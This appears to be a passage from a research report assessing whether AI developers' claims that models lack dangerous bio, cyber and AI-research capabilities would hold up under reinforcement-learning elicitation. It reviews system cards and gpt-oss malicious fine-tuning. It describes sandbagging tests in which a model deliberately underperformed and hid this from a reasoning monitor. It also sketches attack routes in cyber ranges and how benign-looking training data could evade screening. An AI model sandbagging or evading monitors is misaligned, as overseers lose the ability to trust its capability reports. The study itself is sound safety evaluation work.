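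The remaining two tests had harder baselines. In ProtocolQA Open-Ended, a model reads a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, is told what went wrong in the laboratory, and has to explain in its own words how to fix the procedure. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer the same 108 questions. Their median score was 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. No version of o3 or o4-mini reached 54%, and only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing passed 42%. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people usually gain only by doing the work, both models beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but not the experts' consensus (80%).

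OpenAI compares these scores with the experts' but does not state what score would have counted as High. It bases its inability claim on a judgement about all the results together. Elicitation clearly affected those results. Without a helpful-only version, o3 would have stayed below the median expert on ProtocolQA, and the long questions would have measured mostly refusals.

Reinforcement learning could have further narrowed the gap between o3 and the experts. The best ProtocolQA score was between 42% and 54%, so o3 needed at most 12 more points to match the experts' consensus. Short written answers with an agreed correction are easy to grade, and a model that already gets many of them right produces plenty of successes for training to reinforce. A score above the consensus would have removed one of the few comparisons that still favoured the experts, though it wouldn't have proved that novices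 could build a weapon.

### The case in cybersecurity

OpenAI defines High capability in cybersecurity as removing existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers could use. The testers gave o3 and o4-mini a computer with common hacking tools, ran each of more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges 16 times, and reported pass@12.

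On that measure, o3 solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones, while o4-mini solved 80%, 55% and 41%. Both did far better than o1, which had solved 13% at each of the two harder levels. OpenAI attributed the gains to better use of tools and of long attempts. It still judged that neither model had succeeded sufficiently at the professional level, but did not say what success rate would have been enough.

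The assessment therefore relies mostly on a new test, the cyber range, in which the model must carry out a whole attack on a small simulated network. The harder scenario imitates an online retailer. Starting from one compromised machine, the model must find an administrator's password on an unprotected server, log in to the shop's web server, install a program there that accepts commands, and use it to reach customer data in cloud storage. The easier scenario has two machines and a password left in a plain text file. The model must use the password to get into the second machine, then exploit a badly built service to gain full control.

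OpenAI ran each scenario in three ways: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan, and with partial code for the solution. No model completed either scenario unaided or with the plan. Both o3 and o4-mini completed them with fairly high accuracy when given the partial code. OpenAI concluded that neither model posed a high risk of autonomous operations. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested both models separately, found that neither solved any of its four hard challenges.

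The range results are much better evidence of inability than the capture-the-flag scores, because the models failed at the task that the threshold describes. They are weaker evidence of what the models could learn. OpenAI made 30 attempts at the retailer scenario in each configuration. If all 30 unaided attempts failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as about 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. For the 16 attempts at the easier scenario, the figure is about 17%.

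The three configurations also form a sequence of training tasks. A model that succeeds with partial code could practise in that setting first, then with less of the code, then with only a plan. Prakash and Buvanesh's puzzle experiment depended on this kind of mixture of easier and harder tasks. OpenAI could also track intermediate steps, such as whether the model had found the web server's password. In the easier scenario, o4-mini completed all the tracked steps unaided and failed only at the final exploit. This doesn't show that training would have worked, since with only two scenarios a model might have memorised the route. But these failures look closer to a point where training could start than one would guess from a score of zero alone.

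### What could customers have done with o4-mini?

The system card for o3 and o4-mini does not mention OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service, so it gives no estimate of the capabilities customers could reach with it. The card also does not indicate whether OpenAI thought opening the service required a new assessment under its framework. OpenAI may have assessed the service internally or in another document.

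Readers can infer from the card which of its claims customer training was most likely to undermine. Such training was fairly unlikely to undermine the claim about whole cyber operations, because the service reportedly accepted only single-turn tasks.

A ProtocolQA question on laboratory troubleshooting, by contrast, fits in one prompt, its answer fits in one reply, and another model can grade that answer against an expert's correction. A customer with a few thousand ordinary protocols could have introduced errors into them and trained o4-mini to find the mistakes. The training data would not have included anything that a screening system would recognise as weapons work, and many legitimate laboratories would want such a tool.

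How much o4-mini would have gained is an empirical question. A test matched to the service would have been cheap by OpenAI's standards, because it would have needed only the tasks and graders that the company was offering to customers. Wallace and colleagues did make trial runs on o4-mini during their gpt-oss work, but they had the access of OpenAI staff, so those runs don't establish what a customer could have done.

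### What a High or Critical rating leaves to be ruled out

OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, partly as a precaution. Astra exceeded the company's indicative thresholds on three of the four relevant tests, but OpenAI says further laboratory studies with human participants might reverse the conclusion. OpenAI had also started counting every refusal as a correct answer, which raised Astra's score on the tacit-knowledge questions from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold. This adjustment gives an easy-to-compute upper bound on what the model would score if it never refused, but it does not account for skills the model could acquire through training.

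On ProtocolQA, Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct, below the experts' score of 54% that served as the threshold. OpenAI treats Astra as High, yet it fell short of the same score that o3 had failed to reach. This casts some doubt on how much the comparison with experts could have established in 2025.

Once OpenAI had accepted a High rating for Astra, it no longer needed to show that the model could not help novices. It still had to show that the model was below Critical, the level at which it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. RL elicitation might have shown how far the model exceeded the High threshold, but the safeguards for High applied regardless.

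The evidence that Astra is below Critical comes from four prediction tasks, for which OpenAI set provisional thresholds after consulting outside experts.

| Task | Threshold | Astra's closest reported score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammalian cells | 0.75 | 0.45, helpful-only |
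| Which mutations appear as a virus and its host co-evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58, helpful-only |

Removing refusals made little difference. The helpful-only version did slightly better than the released one on cell entry and co-evolution, and slightly worse on the human protein. Scores were closest on the viral-shell task, where GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and Astra all scored between 0.528 and 0.534. These models differ a good deal in other respects, so general ability probably isn't what limits the score. All four tasks have numerical answers that a program could grade, as reinforcement learning requires, but an attacker would need experimental data that few people have.

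In a fifth test, which OpenAI is retiring, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Astra scored 0%, against 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Choosing one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, so Astra's zero probably reflects how it answered, perhaps by naming several proteins or none. A short run of reinforcement learning would presumably teach it to name one, which could raise the score most of the way to the old threshold of 30% without adding any knowledge of biochemistry.

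The move from High to Critical also changes the relevant attacker. A novice may not be able to run reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's threat model for Critical concerns experts, and the groups it considers in biology include state programmes and insiders. These attackers could afford the training that the list of methods omits, but they would still need access to the model. OpenAI's guide offers reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, so an outsider would have to steal Astra's parameters to train it.

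OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on direct evidence, not just as a precaution. Working without expert guidance, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then took another 12 to adapt it to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Under-elicitation cannot undermine this finding, because better elicitation could only reveal more capability. Critical is the framework's top level, so there is no higher level to rule out, and the remaining argument is entirely about safeguards.

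The same problem arises with the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the card on 22 September. OpenAI treats both as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. On a set of vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ends, Astra built working exploits in 31.5% of cases, Sol in 5.5% and Luna in none. OpenAI's main argument for Sol is that it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already placed below Critical. That compares the two models without further training. Reinforcement learning could build on Sol's occasional successes, and a computer can check automatically whether an exploit runs. The published scores do not show how much such training would narrow the gap with Astra.

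OpenAI skipped the biology tests for Critical on Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every biology test for High. Skipping them is reasonable if the weaker model would also gain less from training, but OpenAI does not examine that assumption in the card.

OpenAI places all three GPT-6 models below High in AI self-improvement. Astra found the cause of 32 out of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, a result the company puts below its indicative threshold. OpenAI documents its elicitation here only with a caveat. This omission is harder to excuse by lack of access, because the developer is the actor best placed to use a model for AI research. It has the parameters, the computing power and a large supply of research tasks with known solutions.

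Sandbagging is also a concern for every remaining claim that Astra cannot do something. When OpenAI's testers told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had asked for this behaviour, so it is not evidence that Astra held back in the capability tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect sandbagging if Astra did hold back. Training the model with rewards for correct answers would be one way to check whether sandbagging caused a low score, as long as the model sometimes answered correctly during training.

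## What do the reports of Anthropic, Google and other developers say?

Anthropic's recent claims about what its Claude models cannot do rest largely on experts' judgement and on comparisons with earlier models. RL elicitation could matter a good deal for the claims about hacking, where a computer can grade the attempts. It would be hard to carry out for novel biological weapons, because nobody can grade a new weapon design quickly. It is least relevant to the claim about the speed of AI research, which Anthropic bases on the progress it has made.

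### Anthropic's reports before Mythos 5

In 2025, Anthropic tied its safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. The *System card* on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes tests including long virology tasks, attempts to get DNA orders past screening, and trials of how much the models help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was helpful enough to require ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. It still claimed that Opus 4 lacked the capabilities that would require ASL-4, for which experts did a separate round of red-teaming.

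Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 too, again as a precaution. According to the model's card, Anthropic's policy required a full new round of tests after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale that also counts better methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation. By including the second condition, Anthropic acknowledges that a model can become notably more capable without being rebuilt. But that condition deals with such gains after they have built up, whereas RL elicitation would try to measure them in advance.

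Anthropic has described training a model on test-like tasks, though not hazardous ones. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company explained that it had trained the model on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. It then scored the model on a semi-private set of puzzles that it had kept out of training. An RL elicitation study would similarly train a model on one set of tasks and score it on another. Readers of a puzzle benchmark need to know about such training because it makes the model look more capable, whereas in a test of hacking or virology it would make a low score more convincing evidence that the model lacks the capability.

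Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 (copies saved at different points in training) to see how capabilities related to catastrophic risk developed. Some were helpful-only, so these tests get the label "other fine-tuning or a helpful-only model reported".

Anthropic also looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6. Another Claude model graded transcripts for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort, and a researcher read the ones it flagged. The testers then examined cases where a later snapshot scored much worse than an earlier one. They found no explicit sandbagging, but they acknowledged in the system card (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*) that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" if the model never put it into words. Comparing snapshots can reveal an ability that the model once showed and later hid, but not the abilities that further training is meant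 to find, which no snapshot ever showed.

Starting with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put less weight on whether a model had crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of that model's system card. It now publishes regular risk reports on all its models and uses each system card to explain what a new model changes. As a result, many of its claims now compare one model with another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic argues that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 is below the threshold for automated AI research because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

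The comparison holds for the models as tested, but it does not establish an upper limit on what Sonnet 5 could do after training on research tasks. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-6 Luna.

### Novel biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic calls its two thresholds in this area CB-1, for help with known types of weapon, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. It treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, so its remaining claim is that they lack CB-2 capabilities.

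Anthropic has become less sure of that claim. It called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, the group CB-2 is about. The claim therefore depends on distinguishing between helping such a team and replacing experts it could not otherwise find. Anthropic placed the next model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

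Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, builds on its case for Mythos 5.1. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic argues that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. These weaknesses limited how far Opus 5.5 could stand in for scarce human experts. This argument is better than a comparison of total scores because it identifies what the model does badly. But any doubt about Mythos 5.1 also applies to Opus 5.5, and training aimed directly at a weakness might still fix it even if ordinary training did not.

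Anthropic published more detail in November with Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The card's account of the expert trials covers one exercise involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes this account at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

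The model clearly saved the participants time. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage exercise, and 14 of the 16 in the other, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions produced with Opus 5.5. If the teams used the full 16 hours, or two working days, the speed-up was more than sevenfold, up from about fourfold with Opus 5.5.

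The model stayed below CB-2 because the reports were not good enough. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new a minor variation was. Teams also had operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the product and its tools rather than to the model.

These failures differ in how easily someone could remove them:

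- Problems with tools need a better scaffold, not more training. A well-funded team would presumably build one, so to that extent the trials understate what it could achieve.
- Poor judgement of novelty might respond to reinforcement learning. A trainer could have the model rank past research ideas by novelty and reward it for agreeing with specialists. The data would be innocent, although expensive to collect.
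- Feasibility is much harder to train for. The real test of a design is laboratory work, which can take weeks, and reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every attempt. A single group of 64 attempts would mean 64 designs to assess. A trainer could use expert ratings or another model as the grader, but the model might then learn to write plausible plans rather than workable ones.

More training could therefore plausibly weaken the CB-2 claim, mainly by improving the model's judgement. A failed training run would only weakly support the claim, because the grader might have caused the failure. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz makes a related point about prompting, arguing that better instructions could fix some of that model's failures in experiments, so the model should be judged by what a smart user can get out of it.

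Anthropic's critics also cannot tell how much improvement the company would require before judging that a model had reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below that threshold, but asks what result would have led Anthropic to conclude otherwise.

### Hacking and influence operations

Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has not reached Tier 2 in cybersecurity, which is the ability to "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously", developing new offensive capabilities and adapting to stay inside a target. Anthropic also saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, although it matched or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation reported in the Opus 5.5 card.

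Reinforcement learning is well suited to exploit writing. Mythos 5.2 succeeded on 341 of the 869 exploit-writing tasks in ExploitGym, some of which have no solution. The solved tasks would supply rewards from the start of training, though the total doesn't show whether the model ever succeeds at the other 528. Better exploit writing would remove one of the obstacles to a complete autonomous operation, but others would remain.

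Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". Leaving out such training is a sensible precaution because it gives ordinary users a less dangerous model. But it also makes the model's cyber scores a poorer guide to what it could learn, since someone who stole its parameters could still get the easiest gains from further training. An RL elicitation run would therefore be more informative for Opus 5 than for a model already trained to hack as well as possible.

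Anthropic's tests of influence operations are the clearest case of using a helpful-only model to support a claim that a model lacks a capability. In these tests, a model plans and runs a simulated covert campaign, and testers score the campaign's effectiveness. The fully trained version of Opus 5 kept refusing, but the helpful-only version stayed well below the capability needed to run an operation autonomously.

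The same test could not support such a claim for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that a helpful-only variant scored in the range associated with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. It classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated. The helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 and better than Opus 5. RL elicitation would take little extra work because the simulation already produces a score, but the model might learn to exploit the quirks of simulated people instead of becoming more persuasive to real people.

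### The speed of AI research

In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic presented its finding on AI research as two statements rather than an ordinary test result. The company wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, which describes what happened at Anthropic when its staff used the models. It also wrote that the model was far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers, which is a claim about what the model can do.

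To measure the pace, Anthropic tracks how fast its models' scores rise on the AECI, its version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It then divides the recent rate of improvement by the earlier one. METR, which reviewed the work with access to internal data, obtained 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

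Under-elicitation does not necessarily distort this ratio. If every model scores the same number of points below its true ability, the rate at which scores rise is unchanged. The ratio comes out too low only if this shortfall has been growing faster than it used to, for example because newer models have more untapped skill at long tasks. RL elicitation on a single model could not detect that. It would require giving several generations of models the same training and comparing the gains.

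The choice of models has affected Anthropic's estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. Adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9.

The threshold also applies only to acceleration due to AI. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Assuming the contributions simply add, a ratio of 1.9 means the pace rose by 0.9 times the old pace. If AI accounts for more than half of that increase, AI alone has raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the old one. At the top of METR's interval, the range would be 1.9 to 2.8. METR's central estimate therefore falls short of a doubling due to AI, but its interval does not exclude one.

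Anthropic's estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88, and when it refitted the data 100 times, 32 of the estimates were 2 or more. Mowshowitz argues that nobody can confidently deny a doubling on that evidence. He is right about the total, although the part due to AI would presumably reach 2 less often.

This finding was partly superseded on 10 November 2026, a day after the date on the Mythos 5.2 card, when Anthropic amended its share prospectus to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the filing and the card are compatible because Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, whereas the card covers one model and describes its own negative assessment as uncertain. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows for both. METR thinks the change may have come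 late. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

More training on the task would affect these statements in different ways. It would hardly change the record of past progress, which already includes whatever elicitation Anthropic's researchers managed in their daily work. They had every reason to get as much as they could from the models, and those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR collected that figure through informal polls and interviews, so it measures impressions.

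The claim that a model cannot replace researchers is more open to doubt. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. It judged that this version probably could not automate the whole research process, but Anthropic told it that the model had solved a clear majority of a set of tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Mowshowitz speculates that Anthropic weakened the released model on purpose. Whatever the reason, the released model's scores understate what this line of models can achieve. Like OpenAI, Anthropic could train its models further on research tasks, and such training would be ordinary product development for a company that wants better research tools.

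Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers.

### xAI and Google

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) makes no inability claim in biology. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through the company's programming interface and 71% in its consumer app, against 22.1% for human experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and added filters. The 11-point difference between two products built on the same model is also a reminder of how much a score can depend on the set-up.

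In cybersecurity, xAI does claim a limit, citing third-party testing to show that Grok 4 remained below a human professional at carrying out an attack from start to finish. On CyBench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, the model solved 43% without guidance. xAI removed safeguards before testing for dangerous capabilities, but does not specify whether it removed only the filters and system prompt (standing instructions to the model) or the safety training as well. In the card, xAI does not mention training for the tests or warn that further elicitation could raise the scores, so the claim is labeled "nothing said".

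xAI decided that its basic refusal policy was enough for cyber risks because models were still much weaker than professionals at complete attacks. A 43% success rate on automatically graded challenges is a promising starting point for reinforcement learning, and xAI had used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to build Grok 4. A training run on hacking tasks would have shown how far someone who obtained the parameters could narrow that gap.

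xAI did not test radiological or nuclear capabilities at all. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information, which therefore seldom enters the training data, and that the materials are hard to obtain. RL elicitation would do little to this argument. Reinforcement learning improves how a model uses what it knows, but it cannot easily supply secret facts, and it cannot supply uranium.

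Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, criticises Google's account of its Gemini 3 Pro safety tests as brief and notes that the company withheld results. Without the scores, readers cannot judge how far the model falls below a threshold.

The table has no label for Google's Gemini models, for Meta, or for the open-weight releases of Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Nvidia. These developers may still have published something on the subject.

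"Not assigned" marks claims whose stated grounds are not enough to determine which label fits. Anthropic may still describe training for those tests elsewhere in its cards.

| Developer and model | Capability said to be absent | Stated grounds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Running an influence operation autonomously | Low score by a helpful-only version in a simulated campaign | Other fine-tuning or helpful-only |
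| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-2, help with novel weapons | Weaknesses shared with Mythos 5.1 | Not assigned |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Sustained doubling of research speed due to AI | Observed pace of progress, not a test score | Not assigned |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2, help with novel weapons | Expert trials, with low feasibility and poor judgement of novelty | Not assigned |
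| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Tier 2, fully autonomous cyber operations | The company's assessment of its cyber capabilities | Not assigned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Professional-level hacking from start to finish | Third-party testing | Nothing said |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Meaningful help with radiological or nuclear weapons | Restricted information and materials; no test | Nothing said |

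## What happened when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to test gpt-oss?

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, the two fields where it thought an attacker's training might plausibly bring the model up to High capability. On four biology tests, training on hazardous tasks added only 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points beyond the gains from removing the model's refusals and letting it use a web browser. On hacking challenges, any gain was too small to distinguish from noise. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below High in both fields and released its parameters on 5 August 2025.

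This work qualifies as "RL elicitation reported", unlike any claim in OpenAI's six cards for closed models. How strongly it supports the conclusion depends on how hard OpenAI tried and how far below High the scores were.

### The attacker and the training

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker will modify the model before using it.

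The study used the larger of the two gpt-oss models, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues trained a near-final copy, while most results in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) come from the release version, so the numbers in the two documents don't match exactly.

OpenAI assumed the attacker described earlier, who has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but can't build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, used here for illustration, that would cost $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. So if this attacker can't train their own model, the reason would have to be a lack of expertise more than a lack of money.

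OpenAI's tests did not cover richer actors. METR, which reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then releases it for others to build on.

OpenAI used the same reinforcement-learning system that it uses for its own reasoning models, and set gpt-oss to its highest reasoning effort in both training and testing. Few attackers would have a system as good. But Wallace and colleagues do not report how much computing their runs used, so a reader can't tell whether it was close to the budget they assumed an attacker would have.

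OpenAI made several versions of gpt-oss. One had only its refusals removed. Another went through a biology training run that included the same refusal-removing data, and a third went through a separate cybersecurity training run. OpenAI has not released any of these versions.

### Biology

In the biology run, the model learned to search the web while reasoning. The training tasks came from public and in-house biology question sets, browsing data that OpenAI had made for deep research, and synthetic exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues created these exercises because the model had trailed human experts most at debugging protocols in early experiments. They note that assembling some of this data takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so the result is more of an upper bound for novices.

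Three of the four main tests also appear in the o3 card: the multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the long questions on the stages of making a weapon, and ProtocolQA. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, was new. Scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, then described what would happen if a step were done wrong. The model has to identify the mistake. Twelve other experts answered one question on each of the 52 protocols, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

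The table gives the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues chart. The rival open models had no browser or extra training.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long weapon questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, unmodified | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browser | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
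| The same, with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, helpful-only, with browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding the browser. The results of the first two tests fit that explanation. The long weapon questions were the only ones the unmodified model often refused, and getting it to answer at all accounted for 62.5 of the 71.5 points it gained there. On tacit knowledge, the browser added 8.4 points and the biology training added 0.3.

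Nothing helped much on the two troubleshooting tests. ProtocolQA is the more informative of the two because the team had made training data specifically for that skill. The biology training added 2.6 points, but the version without refusals had started four points lower than the unmodified model, and the final score was only 1.7 points higher than at the outset. The test has 108 questions, so each point is about one question, and differences this small may well be chance. The synthetic exercises may also have been a poor match for the test, because o3 planted the errors in them, and errors generated by a model could be easier to find than errors chosen by a biologist.

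The published accounts differ on two details in the table. Wallace and colleagues write that the trained model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, but their chart shows it 1.2 points lower, and the model card also ranks o3 first. The two models are effectively tied. Wallace and colleagues also describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as the 80th-percentile expert's score, whereas OpenAI calls it the experts' consensus score and gives their median as 42%. The trained gpt-oss scored far below both figures.

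The o3 score on ProtocolQA is also new. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only o3 with web browsing passed the experts' median. METR explains that an earlier version of the test overestimated performance and that OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. On the corrected version, o3 scored 39.2%, below the median. The flaw had therefore inflated a score that OpenAI used to judge how close o3 was to High.

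SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests covering practical virology, work with particular pathogens, basic laboratory methods, and specialist knowledge that few biologists have. Wallace and colleagues report that, on average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also did manual red-teaming and set the model longer design tasks. Based on all of this work, OpenAI says the trained model remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

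### Cybersecurity

For the hacking run, Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, some at high-school level, some at college level and some with no assigned level. The model worked in a terminal with common security tools installed and could browse the web. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

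Giving the model a browser made cheating possible, because people publish solutions to these challenges online. The team had o3 list the sites that hosted solutions, then blocked those sites and nearly all pages that contained a challenge's name or flag. They saw no cheating in the runs.

On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. The paper calls these 95% intervals, but according to a footnote they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90% intervals. They account only for variation between repeated attempts at the same challenges, and would be wider if they also accounted for the choice of challenges. In OpenAI's card, the trained model is three points behind o3.

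The other test was a set of five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Every model scored 0% when given only the goal and a login key. Wallace and colleagues write that models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", but the card reports that no model solved any scenario even with hints. Differences between the two versions of gpt-oss can't fully explain the discrepancy, because the card's statement also covers o3. Perhaps the paper's hints included partial solution code.

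#### Why the training added so little

Wallace and colleagues point out that removing refusals and browsing the web, which had both helped in biology, did not help with the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss already never refused these tasks. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing found something that advanced the task in only 4%.

Most of the remaining failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long its tools could run, wasted time on slow commands, made formatting errors in tool calls, or dropped a promising approach too early. It had already been trained extensively to work through long tasks with tools, so the team was not surprised that 264 more challenges made little difference.

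This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves open what a longer run would have done. Outcome-based reinforcement learning can correct poor time management, because an attempt that runs out of time earns no reward. The model also had successes to learn from, since it did well on the easiest challenges. Either a few hundred challenges were too few to change its habits, or a model of this size cannot do much better, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

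The cybersecurity training set consisted of capture-the-flag challenges, which are much shorter than a cyber range and need less planning. The 0% score on the ranges therefore measures how well training on short challenges carries over to whole operations, rather than what an attacker could achieve by building practice networks and training on those. Training on practice networks would have been a closer test of the capability that OpenAI's threshold describes, though more expensive to prepare.

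#### Other methods

The team also tried supervised fine-tuning, which Clymer and colleagues had called the gold standard for inability arguments. They trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3, first as written and then as reworded by gpt-oss, but neither version helped. They also had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best, which helped slightly. No additional method added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

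An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores they had:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, k is the number of attempts, and α accounts for a model's tendency to fail repeatedly in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. The lower α is, the less each new attempt adds. On this curve, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

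A chart caption in the paper also gives hundreds of attempts for a lower target, 50%. The formula gives a somewhat smaller number. Going from 100% unsolved to 25% unsolved means halving the failures twice. If attempts are independent, each halving takes the same number of attempts, so reaching 50% would take about 184. With α below 1, the first halving takes fewer attempts than the second, so reaching 50% would take fewer than 184.

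Both figures are rough because the formula treats all the challenges as equally hard and assumes that the model will eventually solve every one. If some are beyond it, the real curve flattens out, and the model could need far more attempts to reach 75%, or never reach it. Wallace and colleagues think that hundreds of attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced group that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities on its own machines. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

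### The trial runs on o4-mini

OpenAI tried the method on o4-mini before it had results for gpt-oss. METR and the other reviewers saw an early draft with preliminary scores for a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini, along with transcripts of its tests. Neither the paper nor the model card contains those scores. It is also unclear how much of o4-mini's training was on hazardous tasks and how much only removed refusals.

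The missing numbers would help in estimating the most that customers could get out of o4-mini through OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service.

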